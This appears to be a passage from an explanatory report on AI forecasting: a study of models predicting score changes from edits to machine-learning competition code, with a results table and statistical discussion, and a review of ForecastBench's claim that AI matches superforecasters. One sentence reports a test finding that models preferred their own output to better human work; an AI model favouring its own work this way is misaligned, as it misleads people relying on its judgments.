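The researchers started from a middling solution to each of eight past machine-learning competitions, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. Three AI models proposed and made changes, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the current code and score, and the proposed change. The researchers dropped failed runs, which left 269 proposed changes, and measured each change in score in standard deviations of the score changes on the same task.

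| Model | Variation explained (R²) | Average predicted change per unit of actual change | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

The best model explained about half of the variation. Bansal and colleagues calculate that, if results follow a bell curve, picking the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would on average give about 70% of the gain from the best idea. That is useful to a team that can test only a few ideas. But accuracy varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one competition and 0.02 on another, so good performance on some tasks was once again a poor predictor of performance on others.

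The researchers conclude that all the models underestimate large changes. For example, when an idea improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 forecast an improvement of about 1.2 on average. Multiplying every forecast by 2 / 1.2 to correct this would be a mistake. Any imperfect forecaster will seem too timid if we look only at the cases that turned out to be extreme, because nobody could have foreseen all of the luck involved.

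A forecaster needs to know how large the actual change tends to be for a given prediction, rather than the reverse. The slopes of the two regression lines multiply to R², so for Opus 5.5 the second slope is 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80. When it predicted an improvement of 1 standard deviation, the actual improvement was typically about 0.8. Its forecasts were therefore slightly too bold, and the right correction would shrink them. For the other four models the slope is between about 0.6 and 0.7. Judging human experts by the benchmarks that rose fastest would lead to the same mistake.

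Bansal and colleagues didn't ask human researchers to predict the same experiments, so their study can't show whether an expert would have done better. It does show an advantage that AI forecasters have over experts with short track records. A model can quickly make hundreds of forecasts on questions of the right kind, and the organisers can then measure and correct its bias. They have to repeat this for each new model, but that costs far less than collecting as many forecasts from virologists.

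The researchers also checked whether models were too optimistic about their own ideas and found no sign of it. That result may not apply to judging finished work, since Epoch AI's November test found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

### Do AI systems match superforecasters?

The widest test of AI forecasting is the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. Half its questions are generated automatically from data on subjects such as economics, share prices and armed conflict, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, was also the first system to rank above the median superforecaster on the market questions.

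If this is right, it happened sooner than people expected. In a survey published in February, the median superforecaster on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel thought AI would beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Those forecasts could still prove accurate, because matching a score is easier than beating it.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, is sceptical about the benchmark. Its reply to the February survey, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, came before the July results, but several of its objections still apply. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard each set was. Many of the questions reward looking up data more than judgment.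 And with so many systems entering, one could come out ahead by luck.

The institute acknowledges much of this. It says its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. Its statistical test is also weaker than it may sound. The p-value for Cassi AI's system was 0.41, so the data are consistent with equal accuracy but also with a modest lead for either side.

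A fairer comparison has human forecasters and bots answer the same questions before the answers are known. In four quarterly tournaments of this kind between mid-2024 and mid-2025, teams of professional forecasters beat teams of the best bots every time. Those bots used older models, so the results can't establish how the two compare now.

ForecastBench is also only indirect evidence of how well AI systems forecast AI performance. A system that predicts share prices well may have no particular skill at predicting how students will do in a laboratory with a chatbot's help, and its training data ends before the newest models come out. Organisers can test an AI system's skill at these forecasts by giving it the same test questions and recent scores as the experts and recording its forecasts before the results arrive.
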